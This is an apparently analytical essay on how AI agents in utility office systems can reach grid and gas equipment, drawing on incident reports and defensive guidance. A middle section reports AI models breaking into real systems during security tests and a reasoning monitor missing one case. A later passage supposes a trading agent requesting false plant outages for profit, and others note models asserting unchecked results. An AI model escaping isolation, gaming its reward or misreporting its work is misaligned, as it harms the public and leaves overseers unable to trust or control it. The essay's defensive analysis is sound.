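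In May 2021, criminals locked some of the business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. They are not known to have reached the control systems, but the company itself shut down the pipeline, and fuel did not flow again for five days. Drivers in several states queued for petrol.

The company said it stopped the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems. Some news reports, citing people briefed on the matter, said the company was also worried about charging customers correctly because the attack had affected its billing system. If the company's explanation is complete, solid evidence that its business and control networks were separate might have let it keep pumping. If billing was also a reason, even a perfect firewall would not have been enough, because a firewall cannot supply the business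 data that operators need when the office systems are down.

This kind of disruption is common. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 as attacks on supporting systems, such as those that manage logins. Operators could no longer monitor or control the process, even though nobody had directly manipulated the controllers on the equipment.

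An agent can create a new dependence of this kind without anyone deciding to create it. For example, if planners stop keeping their own list of urgent repairs because the ticket agent keeps one, an agent failure can delay field work.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

Poland provides the most detailed recent record of how network separation holds up under attack. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the country's national computer emergency team, concludes that the aim was purely destructive. Security software blocked the attack at the large plant. The wind and solar farms kept generating, but the distribution companies lost contact with them. According to a US government alert that CyberScoop quotes,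 the operator could no longer monitor or control the sites as intended.

Polish distribution companies typically require such sites to exchange data with them over a serial link, a simple connection that carries a narrow set of messages. This separation probably helped. CERT Polska judges that it makes it less likely that an attacker who controls a wind farm can go on to attack the company's own network.

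In August 2026 the team disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Operators responded quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

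The attackers had come from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the distribution company managed. The network was separate from the public internet, but a configuration error let any device on it contact any other. The investigators found in surveys that the same configuration was common in Poland, and they believe it is widespread abroad.

The route did not pass through this plant's office, so a check of the boundary between the office and the control systems would have missed it. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat such a private network as untrusted. A plant that cannot verify how someone else has set up the network should trust it no more than the internet.

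Because maintenance was under way that day, the plant's staff first assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the stoppage by mistake, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. Similarly, if an agent's wrong instruction trips a utility's equipment while a crew is working nearby, people will probably question the crew first, and the agent may keep making the same error.

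### AI tests that were online by mistake

AI developers have also made this kind of mistake about isolation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude model broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions for each test stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

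Anthropic also had trouble finding out which tests had been online. It first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as severe.

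The models were bad at judging whether they were isolated. One tested the connection for a long time and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Another, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later found that a monitoring tool that reads a model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because the tool treated the model's account as true. A utility should therefore use external tests to find out which systems an agent can reach, and give no weight to the agent's own answer.

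Other disclosures from that summer involved different failures. According to Anthropic's July post, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so no isolation failed.

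These tests are weak evidence about how a ticket agent would behave, because their designers had asked the models to break into computers and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The tests are better evidence about the people in charge, who believed a system was isolated without checking. If a utility writes "you have no access to control systems" in an agent's instructions, that sentence does not block the agent's access.

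### What segmentation prevents

Segmentation, the division of a network into zones with strict limits on what passes between them, is still worthwhile despite these failures. CISA calls it one of the most effective security controls for industrial systems. If those limits work, an agent in the work management system cannot open a breaker or change a relay setting, even if it malfunctions badly or someone takes it over. It can still affect grid equipment, but only through approved data and through people. Those routes usually take hours or days, which gives someone a chance to catch a mistake.

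Dragos's experience in 2025 supports this. According to the SANS Institute's summary, attackers in undivided networks moved quickly from entry to damage, while in well-structured networks "the same intrusions were slower, louder, and easier to manage." The summary gives no count of cases, and both organisations sell products or training in this field. In the 2025 SANS survey, regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. Better containment could explain that, but so could larger budgets or better-trained staff.

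CISA warns, however, that people can bridge an air gap or set an access rule too loosely, and it advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for security. It wants utilities to treat segmentation as a policy they keep enforcing and re-testing, particularly where the control network connects to the office network or an outside one. Traffic on a control network changes little from day to day, so an unusual message is easier to spot there than on an office network. It makes sense to repeat the check whenever someone gives an agent a new tool, account or data source.

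Suddenly cutting links in an emergency can itself halt a process or cause a safety incident, so CISA advises security staff to work out with operators which functions can run in isolation and for how long. It also insists on emergency access to control equipment, because a login rule meant to stop intruders could do more harm than an intruder if it locks out an operator during a fault.

The guide also recommends finer divisions within the control side, such as keeping safety systems apart from ordinary controls and setting read and write permissions for individual data points. A utility could apply the same idea to data from the business side, for example by accepting an outage's start and end times from the scheduling system but rejecting any attempt to change a switch's recorded position. Such a filter would stop the ticket agent from altering the control room's record of the grid's state.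 It would still accept a wrong start time in the correct format, and it would not affect a paper work order that a crew takes to the substation.

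## Following a work order to the equipment

A work order can affect equipment without crossing any network boundary, because a crew reads it and does the work. Anyone judging an agent that drafts or edits work orders therefore has to trace each order through the records, reviewers and crews involved, and then ask how automatic devices will react to what the crew has changed. For the worn disconnect switch described earlier, the trace would look like this:

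| Stage | What to find out | Replacing the worn switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the order specifies | Which steps it lists, and which the writer expects someone else to handle | It lists the new switch, but perhaps not a measuring connection that has to move |
| Which records it draws on | Where each fact came from and who last checked it | The asset record gives the rating, and the network model shows which circuits feed the switch |
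| Who reviews it | Who must sign, who may sign, and what each person checks | The planner and outage coordinator see it, but the relay engineer may not |
| What the crew changes | Every connection that will be different, even for an hour | Lines go out of service, and temporary grounds go on |
| How automatic equipment responds | What each device measures, and whether the job affects that measurement | A relay may lose a reading or start measuring a different circuit |

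The last stage is easy to overlook because the order may not mention the automatic equipment. A Massachusetts gas company overlooked it in 2018, with disastrous results.

### The Merrimack Valley disaster

On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, fires and explosions broke out in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley north of Boston. An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and the fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. The fullest account is *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents.

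Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, supplied the area through cast-iron mains that dated from the early 1900s. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure to about 0.5 psi. Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup. A regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a sensing line, opening further if the pressure fell and closing if it rose. Customers had no regulators of their own, so any excess pressure in the main went straight to their stoves and heaters.

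The company was replacing a cast-iron main under South Union Street with a plastic one. Crews laid the plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the system, but they left the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station attached to the old main. This was harmless while gas could flow between the two mains. The company prepared a work package for each job, consisting of a drawing with numbered instructions, but no package covered moving the sensing lines.

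Shortly before 4 p.m. on the day of the accident, a crew closed the valves on a bypass pipe that joined the two mains and then cut the pipe, as instructed. This isolated the old main, and its pressure began to fall. Half a mile away, both regulators sensed the drop and opened fully, letting gas from the 75 psi supply into the 0.5 psi system. At 5:19 p.m. a pipefitter at a nearby house still measured 2.5 psi, five times the normal pressure.

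NiSource's control centre in Ohio could see the pressure through SCADA but could not operate any equipment. SCADA recorded a sudden rise at 3:57, the first alarm sounded at 4:04, and two minutes later the controller called a technician in Massachusetts. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off. It took until the next morning to confirm that the whole system was shut down, and most customers did not get their gas back until December.

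This accident did not require anyone to alter a control system. NTSB investigators found that the crew had followed its instructions and that the regulators worked as designed. The reading accurately showed pressure falling in the old main, but after the crew's work that main no longer supplied anyone, so the reading no longer reflected the pressure customers were getting. An agent with permission only to write the work package could have caused the same accident.

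The backup regulator did not help because it took its reading from the same main. The station could have withstood the failure of either regulator, but not the loss of the main they both relied on. A station can therefore pass a check that removes one device at a time and still be vulnerable to an ordinary maintenance job.

### Why the package left out the sensing lines

The engineer who wrote the package had about a year's experience when he was assigned to the project. He relied mostly on the company's geographic information system (GIS), a computer map of its pipes. Neither the GIS nor the station drawings showed sensing lines. NiSource gave the NTSB a list of ten kinds of station records, six of which had information on sensing lines. These included old paper maps, files of finished jobs, and books that technicians carried in their vehicles. A supervisor said staff called the old books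 "our bibles" and that the books were sometimes more up to date than the new drawings.

The technicians who kept those books worked in the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the regulators. The review form required signatures from engineering and construction, but the measurement and regulation department's signature was optional and nobody obtained it. Managers at three levels of engineering also had to approve the project, and all three told investigators that they had not checked every step.

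Some people knew about the problem. In October 2016 the construction leader emailed the measurement and regulation department that crews would be "eventually moving the static lines", another name for the sensing lines. The leader signed the project reviews before and after that email without objecting that no work order covered the move. The recipient later left the company, and a delay over street paving meant almost everyone on the project had been replaced by 2018. NiSource listed the delay as a contributing factor, but the NTSB disagreed because the same package would have caused the same accident two years earlier.

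A 2015 company notice warned that cutting a regulator off from its sensing line could lead to "a catastrophic event", and it required engineers to consult the department about digging within 25 feet of a station. The crew was more than 2,000 feet away, so the notice did not apply, even though the danger depended on which pipe the sensing lines were attached to rather than on distance from the station.

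A nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that had sensing lines attached. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system can fail and what would result, would have identified the danger in Massachusetts.

### The work clearance and pipe record at San Bruno

Eight years earlier, a vague work document and an incorrect asset record contributed to another gas disaster. On 9 September 2010, a pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) attributes the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe from 1956, which failed when pressure rose during poorly planned electrical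 work at a terminal about 39 miles away.

The work was on the terminal's backup power supply and needed a clearance, a form on which staff describe planned work to the gas control centre and request its approval. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (September 2011), the staff did not name the equipment that the work would affect. They wrote that the terminal would not function normally but did not explain why, and they left the space for the sequence of operations blank. The control centre still approved the clearance.

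During the job, a technician had to phone the control centre to ask whether certain valves would close if they lost power. At 5:21 p.m. a short circuit cut the power to pressure-measuring devices, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Factual Background*. A minute later, regulating valves at the terminal opened, and the pipe burst at 6:11. Nearly an hour after the burst, a control-centre operator still said the work "wasn't supposed to affect anything." The NTSB concluded that with a formal risk assessment, staff might have lowered the incoming pressure or locked the valves in place before starting.

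PG&E's drawings described the burst section as seamless, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (January 2011) reports that it was made of several pieces with welded seams. PG&E's maximum allowable pressure for the line was 400 psi, and the line burst at about 386 psi. An operator who trusted the records would have thought the pipe could withstand that pressure. In a speech quoted in CPUC's *NTSB Finding of Inaccurate PG&E Recordkeeping* (2011), NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said that years of decisions about inspections and operating pressures had relied on "facts that were just plain wrong".

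A correct record might not have prevented the rupture. PG&E had also failed to consider known seam cracks elsewhere on the same line, and regulators had exempted old pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the bad weld.

PG&E's *Stipulations of Fact* (2012), a draft prepared for settlement talks, lists errors in the company's database beyond the one about the burst section, all documented by the NTSB. The wall thickness was an assumed value for about 42% of the line, and the manufacturer was unknown for 79%. Six segments were supposedly under at least 40 feet of soil. The database also listed several segments as 30-inch seamless pipe, although no qualified US manufacturer made such pipe when the line was built.

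For two segments of unknown strength, the database used 33,000 and 52,000 psi instead of the cautious value of 24,000. US design rules show how much such an entry can matter. In its simplest form, the pressure limit for a steel pipe is

P = (2 × S × t ÷ D) × F

where S is the strength of the steel, t the wall thickness, D the diameter and F a safety factor, which is 0.5 in a built-up area like San Bruno. A 30-inch pipe with a wall of 0.375 inches gets a limit of 300 psi if S is 24,000, and 650 psi if S is 52,000. Changing one field in an office database can more than double the pressure that the pipe appears able to bear.

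A wrong record can also mislead a crew directly. In March 2014 a PG&E crew in Carmel, California, drilled into a steel gas main without knowing that it had a plastic pipe inside. Gas escaped and destroyed a vacant house. *Carmel Incident of March 3, 2014* (Singh, 2014), a letter from PG&E's vice president to the regulator, passes on outside engineers' advice that crews should confirm what is in the ground and not rely on maps alone. Courthouse News reports that an unmapped plastic insert had caused a leak in Mountain View seven months earlier.

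A crew can also depart from the document. CPUC (2024) describes a PG&E crew that was clearing gas from a pipe in July 2024, the day before an incident. The crew removed a blind flange (a plate that seals off a pipe) to let in more air and never put it back. The clearance did not include this step, and nobody added it. Anyone who later relied on the clearance would have believed the plate was still there, so a trace also has to cover what the crew reports back.

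### What carries over to electricity

The Merrimack Valley and San Bruno disasters were gas accidents, and the physical harm would be different on an electric grid. When a wrong instruction causes an electrical fault, relays and fuses usually disconnect the circuit in a fraction of a second, so the most likely result is a power cut. The low-pressure gas system in the Merrimack Valley had no comparable device between the station and the customer, though NiSource has since begun installing automatic pressure controls. But electricity can kill a worker instantly, and a missing step in a switching job may leave a conductor live.

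The mechanism behind the harm applies more directly to grid equipment. Voltage regulators and relays also act on measurements taken at particular points. If a job isolates or moves one of those points, the device can respond correctly to a reading that no longer describes the circuit it is meant to protect. Many modern relays detect a lost signal and raise an alarm or block the action, but they may not detect that a plausible reading comes from the wrong place.

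The problem of wrong records also carries over to electrical work, though crews have a good defence against some errors. They test and ground a conductor before touching it, which is the kind of physical check that the outside engineers recommended after Carmel. This catches a drawing that leaves out a second source of power, but not a wrong transformer rating or an out-of-date figure used for a relay setting. These errors may go unnoticed until a hot day or a fault.

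### When an agent drafts the order or corrects the record

The instructions for the last job on South Union Street had the same format as those for the 12 before it, but only this job took the old main out of use. An agent that drafts new packages from old ones would have had 12 good examples, none of which mentioned sensing lines. NiSource had 732 low-pressure gas systems, so an agent using a shared template could have repeated the omission wherever a crew retired a main with sensing lines attached.

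An agent might also have done better than the engineer. It could have searched thousands of old job files for anything attached to the main, and it might have known about El Paso from published accident reports. But much of the information was on paper or in technicians' vehicles, where an agent could not have read it. After searching the GIS, the agent could truthfully have reported that it had found no sensing lines. If the work package had then stated that there were none, a reviewer would have had less reason to ask the technicians.

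Fluent text can also hide missing information. The San Bruno clearance was visibly missing its sequence of operations, and the control centre approved it anyway. A blank space is therefore a weak safeguard, but it gives a careful reader a reason to call the terminal. A language model asked to complete the form would probably write a plausible sequence even if no one had planned the work. A utility can preserve the warning by requiring the agent to name the record behind each step and to leave the step blank if there is none.

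The same applies when an agent cleans up asset records. PG&E's database had entries that software could have flagged as suspicious, such as the 40 feet of soil and the seamless pipe that no qualified US manufacturer made. Finding such entries is a good use for an agent, but letting it fill in the values is riskier. If it gives a pipe of unknown strength the same value as its neighbours, the record may look complete but be wrong. That error can affect every later work order, inspection plan and pressure limit that uses the record, whereas a wrong work order usually affects one job. The agent's estimates should therefore stay marked as estimates until someone has checked the equipment or found the original document.

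Producing work packages faster makes these problems harder to catch. Columbia Gas planned to replace 58 miles of pipe in 2018, and its measurement and regulation department had 11 full-time technicians for all of Massachusetts. If an agent had doubled the number of work packages, the technicians would have had to review twice as many or leave more of them to people who did not know where the sensing lines were.

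Both disasters show that a wrong order can reach equipment, but people wrote the documents in those cases, so they do not show how often an agent would leave out a critical step. Most public information about agents that draft work orders comes from suppliers' descriptions, which cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Accident reports may not provide enough evidence soon either. NiSource did not require staff to document conversations about sensing lines, and the NTSB could not establish exactly how the departments had failed to make a plan. If a utility does not record which parts of an order an agent wrote, investigators may never learn that the agent was involved.

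A utility could test an agent on its own past jobs before letting it draft live orders. The best cases are near misses in which a crew discovered that a step was missing. In 2014, for example, a NiSource crew in Kentucky nearly hit a sensing line whose purpose it did not know. The utility would give the agent and a group of engineers the records available at the time and count how many of the missing steps each found. Unpublished cases are better because the model's training data may include the famous ones. In some tests, the utility should also remove the record that contains the answer, to see whether the agent reports the gap or invents something to fill it.

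The number of test jobs also matters. If the agent finds the missing step in all 30 test jobs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. A utility that issues 1,000 such orders a year would need a much larger test, or another check on each order, before relying on that result.

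## Following switching recommendations and outage schedules to the grid

Before a crew can replace the worn disconnect, the utility needs a switching order as well as a work order. A wrong work order mostly affects equipment near the job, but a switching mistake, or correct switching at the wrong time, can push power onto other lines within a second and black out distant cities. An agent can influence both the switching steps and their timing, even though people open and close the switches.

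### How a switching order reaches the equipment

The person who writes the switching order starts with the equipment the crew will touch and uses the network diagram to find every source that could feed it. Those sources determine which devices to open, tag and ground, and in what sequence.

Engineers separately study whether the grid will meet the N-1 rule while the equipment is out of service, using the demand, generation and other outages forecast for the planned hours. The switching sequence stays correct as long as the substation's layout doesn't change, perhaps for years, but the study applies only to the conditions the engineers assumed, which can change in a few hours.

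On the day, the control-room operator and the field technician confirm they have the same order. The operator reads each step aloud, the technician repeats it, and the operator confirms or corrects it, which catches a misheard switch number. After completing each step, the technician writes down the time.

An agent could draft a switching sequence, propose an hour for an outage, or suggest a switching action when a line is close to overload. The agents known to be in use screen outage requests rather than write switching orders, so for now an agent is more likely to affect the timing of an outage than the switching steps.

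### The Southwest blackout of 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, lost power in an 11-minute disturbance. It began with a skipped step at North Gila, a substation of the utility Arizona Public Service (APS).

Automatic protection had bypassed a bank of series capacitors, which help a long line carry more power, and APS sent a technician to isolate it. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before and had a written order for this one. The operator read out steps 6 to 16, and the technician repeated each one and marked it. He started work only after they had verified all 11.

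The technician carried out step 6 correctly. But he was also trying to find a maintenance crew to help attach grounds for a later step, and he wrote the completion time on the line for step 8. After several minutes discussing the crew, he looked at the sheet to find his place and went on to step 9.

Step 8 would have closed a switch to give the line's current another path. Because that switch was still open, the hand-operated disconnect was carrying current when he opened it in step 9, and an arc formed across the gap. He could not reverse the gearing to close the disconnect, so he stayed beneath the arc and kept cranking, hoping to break it. At 3:27 p.m. the arc joined two of the line's three phases, and relays disconnected the 500-kilovolt line in 43 milliseconds.

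The switching order was correct, so a better draft would not have prevented this. The spoken check also worked, but it could confirm only that the technician understood the steps, not that he later carried them out. An agent that keeps the switching log could make a similar mistake if it took a remark on the radio to mean that step 8 was finished. Under a stricter practice, the operator releases one step at a time and waits for a report after each. This takes longer, but at North Gila the operator would have been expecting a report on step 7.

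### Why the loss of one line caused a blackout

A joint inquiry by US regulators treated the skipped step as the trigger, but concluded that the underlying cause was operators' failure to run the grid in line with the N-1 rule. Under that rule, the grid should withstand the loss of any single line, even one this large. The inquiry attributed the failure mainly to weak planning and poor awareness of current conditions. The same line had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without starting a cascade.

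A neighbouring utility, the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), had a smaller network that ran parallel to the APS line. When the line tripped, some of its power moved onto that network, and the load on each of two IID transformers in the Coachella Valley jumped from 83% to 130% of its normal rating. IID had set the relays to disconnect the transformers at 127%, and both were off within 40 seconds. More lines, transformers and generators then tripped, until a single route was carrying all the power into San Diego. An automatic scheme cut that route when it became overloaded.

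Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's software had calculated that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other beyond its trip point. The IID operator was not watching the results. The display was not visible, and its alarms made no sound. The warning was about losing a transformer rather than the APS line, but the remedy, lowering the load on the transformers beforehand, would also have reduced the damage from the line trip. IID now requires its operators to keep the display open at all times.

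Planners at other companies had also paid too little attention to these transformers. One side of each ran at 92 kilovolts, and US reliability rules generally covered equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. Investigators calculated that with 600 megawatts more generation in the Imperial Valley, near the California end of the line, and 600 megawatts less in Arizona, the transformers would have reached about 111% of their rating and stayed in service. With that generation schedule, the technician's mistake might have put an APS line out of service without cutting off any customers.

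After the trip, APS operators told the regional reliability coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. They did not know that the alternating voltages at its two ends had moved too far out of step for a quick reconnection. The coordinator expected the line back in five or ten minutes and took no action on the main remaining route into San Diego. An agent asked for a restoration time could make the same error if it based its estimate on earlier trips of the line and had no reading of those voltages.

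The same skipped step would probably have caused only a minor incident on a day when the grid met the N-1 rule. So a utility cannot rate an agent's switching advice as low-risk just because similar advice has caused no trouble before.

### The European disturbance of 2006

In 2006, staff in Germany switched off a line as planned and still left the grid insecure. The fullest account is the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission operators.

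In September 2006 a shipyard asked the German grid company E.ON Netz to switch off both 380-kilovolt circuits of the Conneforde–Diele line so that a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. E.ON had disconnected the line for ships several times before. The passage was due at 1 a.m. on 5 November. E.ON studied the outage and told its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which checked their own networks. All three expected heavy loading but no breach of the N-1 rule.

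At about noon on 3 November the shipyard asked E.ON to bring the outage forward by three hours. Some of the preparations did not move with it:

| Preparation | Original time, 1 a.m. on 5 November | New time, 10 p.m. on 4 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E.ON's study of its own grid | Found no breach of the N-1 rule | Found no breach of the N-1 rule |
| Notice to RWE and TenneT | More than a week | Three hours |
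| Limit on power sales from E.ON's grid to the Netherlands | Reduced by 350 megawatts | Not reduced, because the deadline had passed at 8 a.m. on 3 November |
| Forecast data sent to other European operators | Not applicable, as the time had changed | Did not show the outage |

At about 9:30 p.m. on 4 November, RWE calculated that its network would still meet the N-1 rule with the line out, and both neighbours agreed to the switching. E.ON's staff calculated the flows at that moment but relied on experience to judge that the grid would also survive a further loss, although the company's own rules required them to check. They switched off the two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39, and warnings of high flows on other lines appeared immediately.

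More than 600 megawatts had shifted onto a line linking the E.ON and RWE networks. The relay at E.ON's end would trip at 3,000 amperes and the one at RWE's end at 2,100. E.ON's dispatchers said they had not known about the lower setting. RWE said it had already supplied the figure, last updated in 2003. It gave them the figure again by telephone that evening.

UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* adds that E.ON had not analysed how conditions might change over the following hours. Shortly after 10 p.m. the flow on the connecting line rose by another 100 megawatts, and at 10:08 RWE asked E.ON to act urgently. E.ON's staff decided to join two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect the circuits in a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes but had no time to calculate the effect. Later simulations showed that it increased the current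 by 67 amperes.

The line tripped two seconds after they joined the busbars. Within another 15 seconds, a cascade of trips split the European grid into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 megawatts, and more than 15 million households lost power. Operators reconnected the three parts within 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in under two hours.

The investigating committee came from the companies involved and did not audit the data they supplied, so the dispute over the relay settings remains open. The violation of the N-1 rule is less doubtful, because the loss of one line did start a cascade. UCTE names that violation and poor coordination between companies as the two main causes.

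Moving the outage was the first error, but the busbar switching set off the first trip. An agent could have recommended either. It could change the hour with one edit in a scheduling system, even if the sales limit and the neighbours' consent are stored elsewhere and still apply to the old time. Joining busbars was also a natural suggestion, since under German rules operators had to try free measures, such as rearranging circuits, before paying power plants to change their output.

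An agent connected to the grid software might also have helped by calculating the effects of several remedies in the nearly half an hour between the first warnings and RWE's urgent call. During that time, E.ON assumed it had no immediate need to change power plants' output. The agent would still have needed the right relay settings and data on the neighbouring networks.

### The Enron request for a plant outage

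In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, a trader at the energy company Enron deliberately used a power plant outage to influence the grid from an office. Enron's contracts let its traders decide when some plants ran. On 16 January, the trader telephoned a worker at a 52-megawatt plant in Las Vegas and asked the staff to "get a little creative" and invent an excuse for shutting it down.

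According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Reveal Enron’s Power Plant Rigging*, the worker suggested calling the shutdown maintenance, and the trader agreed. The plant was off for several hours the next day while California had rolling blackouts. A federal order at the time required generators to make their power available to the state. NNBW's *New evidence*, a news report on the same call, adds that the trader told the worker not to take notes.

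The request is on the public record because Enron recorded its traders' calls. *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022) traces the request to a transcript filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and explains that the shutdown let Enron avoid a delivery already scheduled for California. It also cites a 2007 decision in which FERC found that Enron's western trading division had withheld generation to manipulate the market.

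A utility in a legal dispute with Enron chose which calls to transcribe, so the transcripts are poor evidence of how common such requests were. The plant provided roughly a thousandth of California's supply, too little to have caused the blackouts by itself. But Enron controlled about 3,500 megawatts through similar contracts, as much as 67 plants of that size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Evidence of Fraud in Power Crisis*, a FERC investigation found that employees of two other energy companies, Williams and AES, had also agreed in spring 2000 to shut down one plant and prolong a maintenance closure at another.

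A false schedule can also affect the grid without help from anyone at a power plant. In May 1999 an Enron trader scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry only 15. The grid operator's software accepted the entry and automatically began to rebalance the system. Nix and colleagues report estimates that this cost Californians between $4.6 million and $7 million. Comparing the entry with the line's capacity would have shown that it was impossible. A false maintenance claim is harder to catch, because cleaning a turbine is a normal reason for an outage and the reviewer may be unable to check whether the turbine needs it.

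There is no public evidence that an AI agent has sought a false outage to make money. But if a company scores an agent on trading profit and also lets it request plant outages, the agent can improve its score by reducing supply. A company can avoid this by not letting the trading agent request outages and by having someone with no stake in the trades confirm that the work is needed. It should also save the agent's messages to plant staff. Investigators could establish what happened in Las Vegas because Enron had kept its recordings.

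### What a reviewer should ask about a recommendation

Suppose an agent recommends replacing the worn switch at 10 p.m. instead of 1 a.m. because a crew is free then. In the earlier example of a town with three 100-megawatt lines, this work meets the N-1 rule only while demand stays within 100 megawatts. If the town needs 90 megawatts at 1 a.m. but 130 at 10 p.m., the agent's proposal breaks the rule. The operator may not notice this without a new study, because the switching steps are the same and the lights stay on when the work begins.

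The reviewer should ask when someone last studied the outage and should look at the calculation itself, because a language model can write "the N-1 rule is met" without running any software. E.ON's staff similarly assumed the rule was met without a calculation. If the outage is rescheduled, the approval should lapse until someone has studied it at the new time.

The reviewer also needs to know what demand, generation and other outages the study assumed, and which neighbouring equipment its model covered. A study that leaves out a neighbour's transformers, or has the wrong relay setting for one end of a line, can show that the grid is secure when it isn't. In 2006 three companies checked their own networks at the planning stage, but nobody checked the combined network for the rescheduled time.

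Conditions can also change after a good study, so the reviewer should ask what has changed since. It helps if each recommendation comes with a limit that the operator can monitor. For the town, the outage could start only if demand is expected to stay below 100 megawatts until the line is back. The operator can check this just before the switching and throughout the work. Software can repeat the study automatically, but someone has to see the result, which did not happen at IID in 2011.

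Finally, the reviewer should ask who knows about the outage, when they were told and whether they could still act. E.ON's neighbours had three hours' notice of the new time, but the deadline for reducing power sales had passed the day before. The reviewer should also ask who wanted the change and why, particularly if that person or agent profits from it.

An agent could answer all these questions convincingly and still be wrong. So the outage system should take the study's time and inputs from the grid software, and the neighbouring operators should send their replies directly to the reviewer.

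## Following crew dispatch and priority lists to the customer

When equipment fails without warning, a utility has minutes to decide where to send its crews, compared with the weeks grid companies can spend reviewing a planned outage. It relies on records in its business systems to make that decision. An agent that ranks repair jobs or maintains those records can therefore influence which customers wait longest for power, even though it cannot restore power itself.

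### How outage reports become a queue

Utilities learn of outages from customers' phone calls and online forms, from the last message many electronic meters send as they lose power, and from SCADA, which shows which breakers have opened. Outage-management software looks up which transformer supplies each address, then traces the lines back towards the substation until it finds a device that could explain all the reports. If six homes on one transformer are out, that transformer's fuse has probably blown, but if homes on five transformers along the same branch are out, the fuse at the start of the branch is a more likely cause. The software groups the reports from all five transformers into one job, so the utility sends one crew instead of five.

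This works only if the records show the right transformer for each home. If a record is wrong, the software may list one fault as two, or add a home to a job that will not restore its power. In the second case, the crew finishes, the dispatcher closes the job, and the home stays without power until someone calls again.

The dispatcher then ranks the jobs. Downed wires and other dangers to life normally come first. For the rest, utilities generally weigh how many customers the fault affects, how long the repair will take, and whether those customers include a hospital, a waterworks or another critical service. The dispatcher also needs a crew that has the right skills, is close enough and has not worked too many hours. An agent could help with any of these steps, but companies have so far published mostly plans and sales material about agents that call out crews.

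### One crew and two faults

Utilities often measure an outage in customer-hours, the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they wait. Suppose a utility has one crew to repair two faults, with no travel time between the faults. Fault A cuts off 2,000 customers and takes 1 hour to repair. Fault B cuts off 100, including a water-pumping station, and takes 3 hours.

| | Repair A first | Repair B first |
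| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault A's customers wait | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Fault B's customers wait | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Customer-hours | 2,000 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 2,400 | 100 × 3 + 2,000 × 4 = 8,300 |
| Pumping station has no power for | 4 hours | 3 hours |

If n is the number of customers and t the repair time, repairing A first saves

n_A × t_B − n_B × t_A = 2,000 × 3 − 100 × 1 = 5,900 customer-hours

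The saving is positive whenever n_A ÷ t_A is larger than n_B ÷ t_B. By this measure, a single crew should start with the fault whose repair restores the most customers per hour of work. In this example, A should come first unless it would take more than 60 hours, so the order is not sensitive to a bad estimate.

An agent that minimises customer-hours would therefore repair A first, and the total does not show that the pumping station waits an extra hour. The effect of that delay depends on how much water the town has stored. If its tank lasts three and a half hours, repairing A first leaves the taps dry for half an hour, while repairing B first avoids this. If the tank lasts six hours, the order does not affect the water supply.

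A utility could give the station extra weight in the ranking, but B would come first only if the station counted as more than 5,901 ordinary customers. Even a weight of 1,000 would not change the order. A weight of 6,000 would put B first even when the tank was full, adding 5,900 customer-hours of outage for no benefit. The utility would do better to ask the water company for a deadline for restoring the station and give that to the agent. The dispatcher might also send a portable generator to the station while the crew repairs A.

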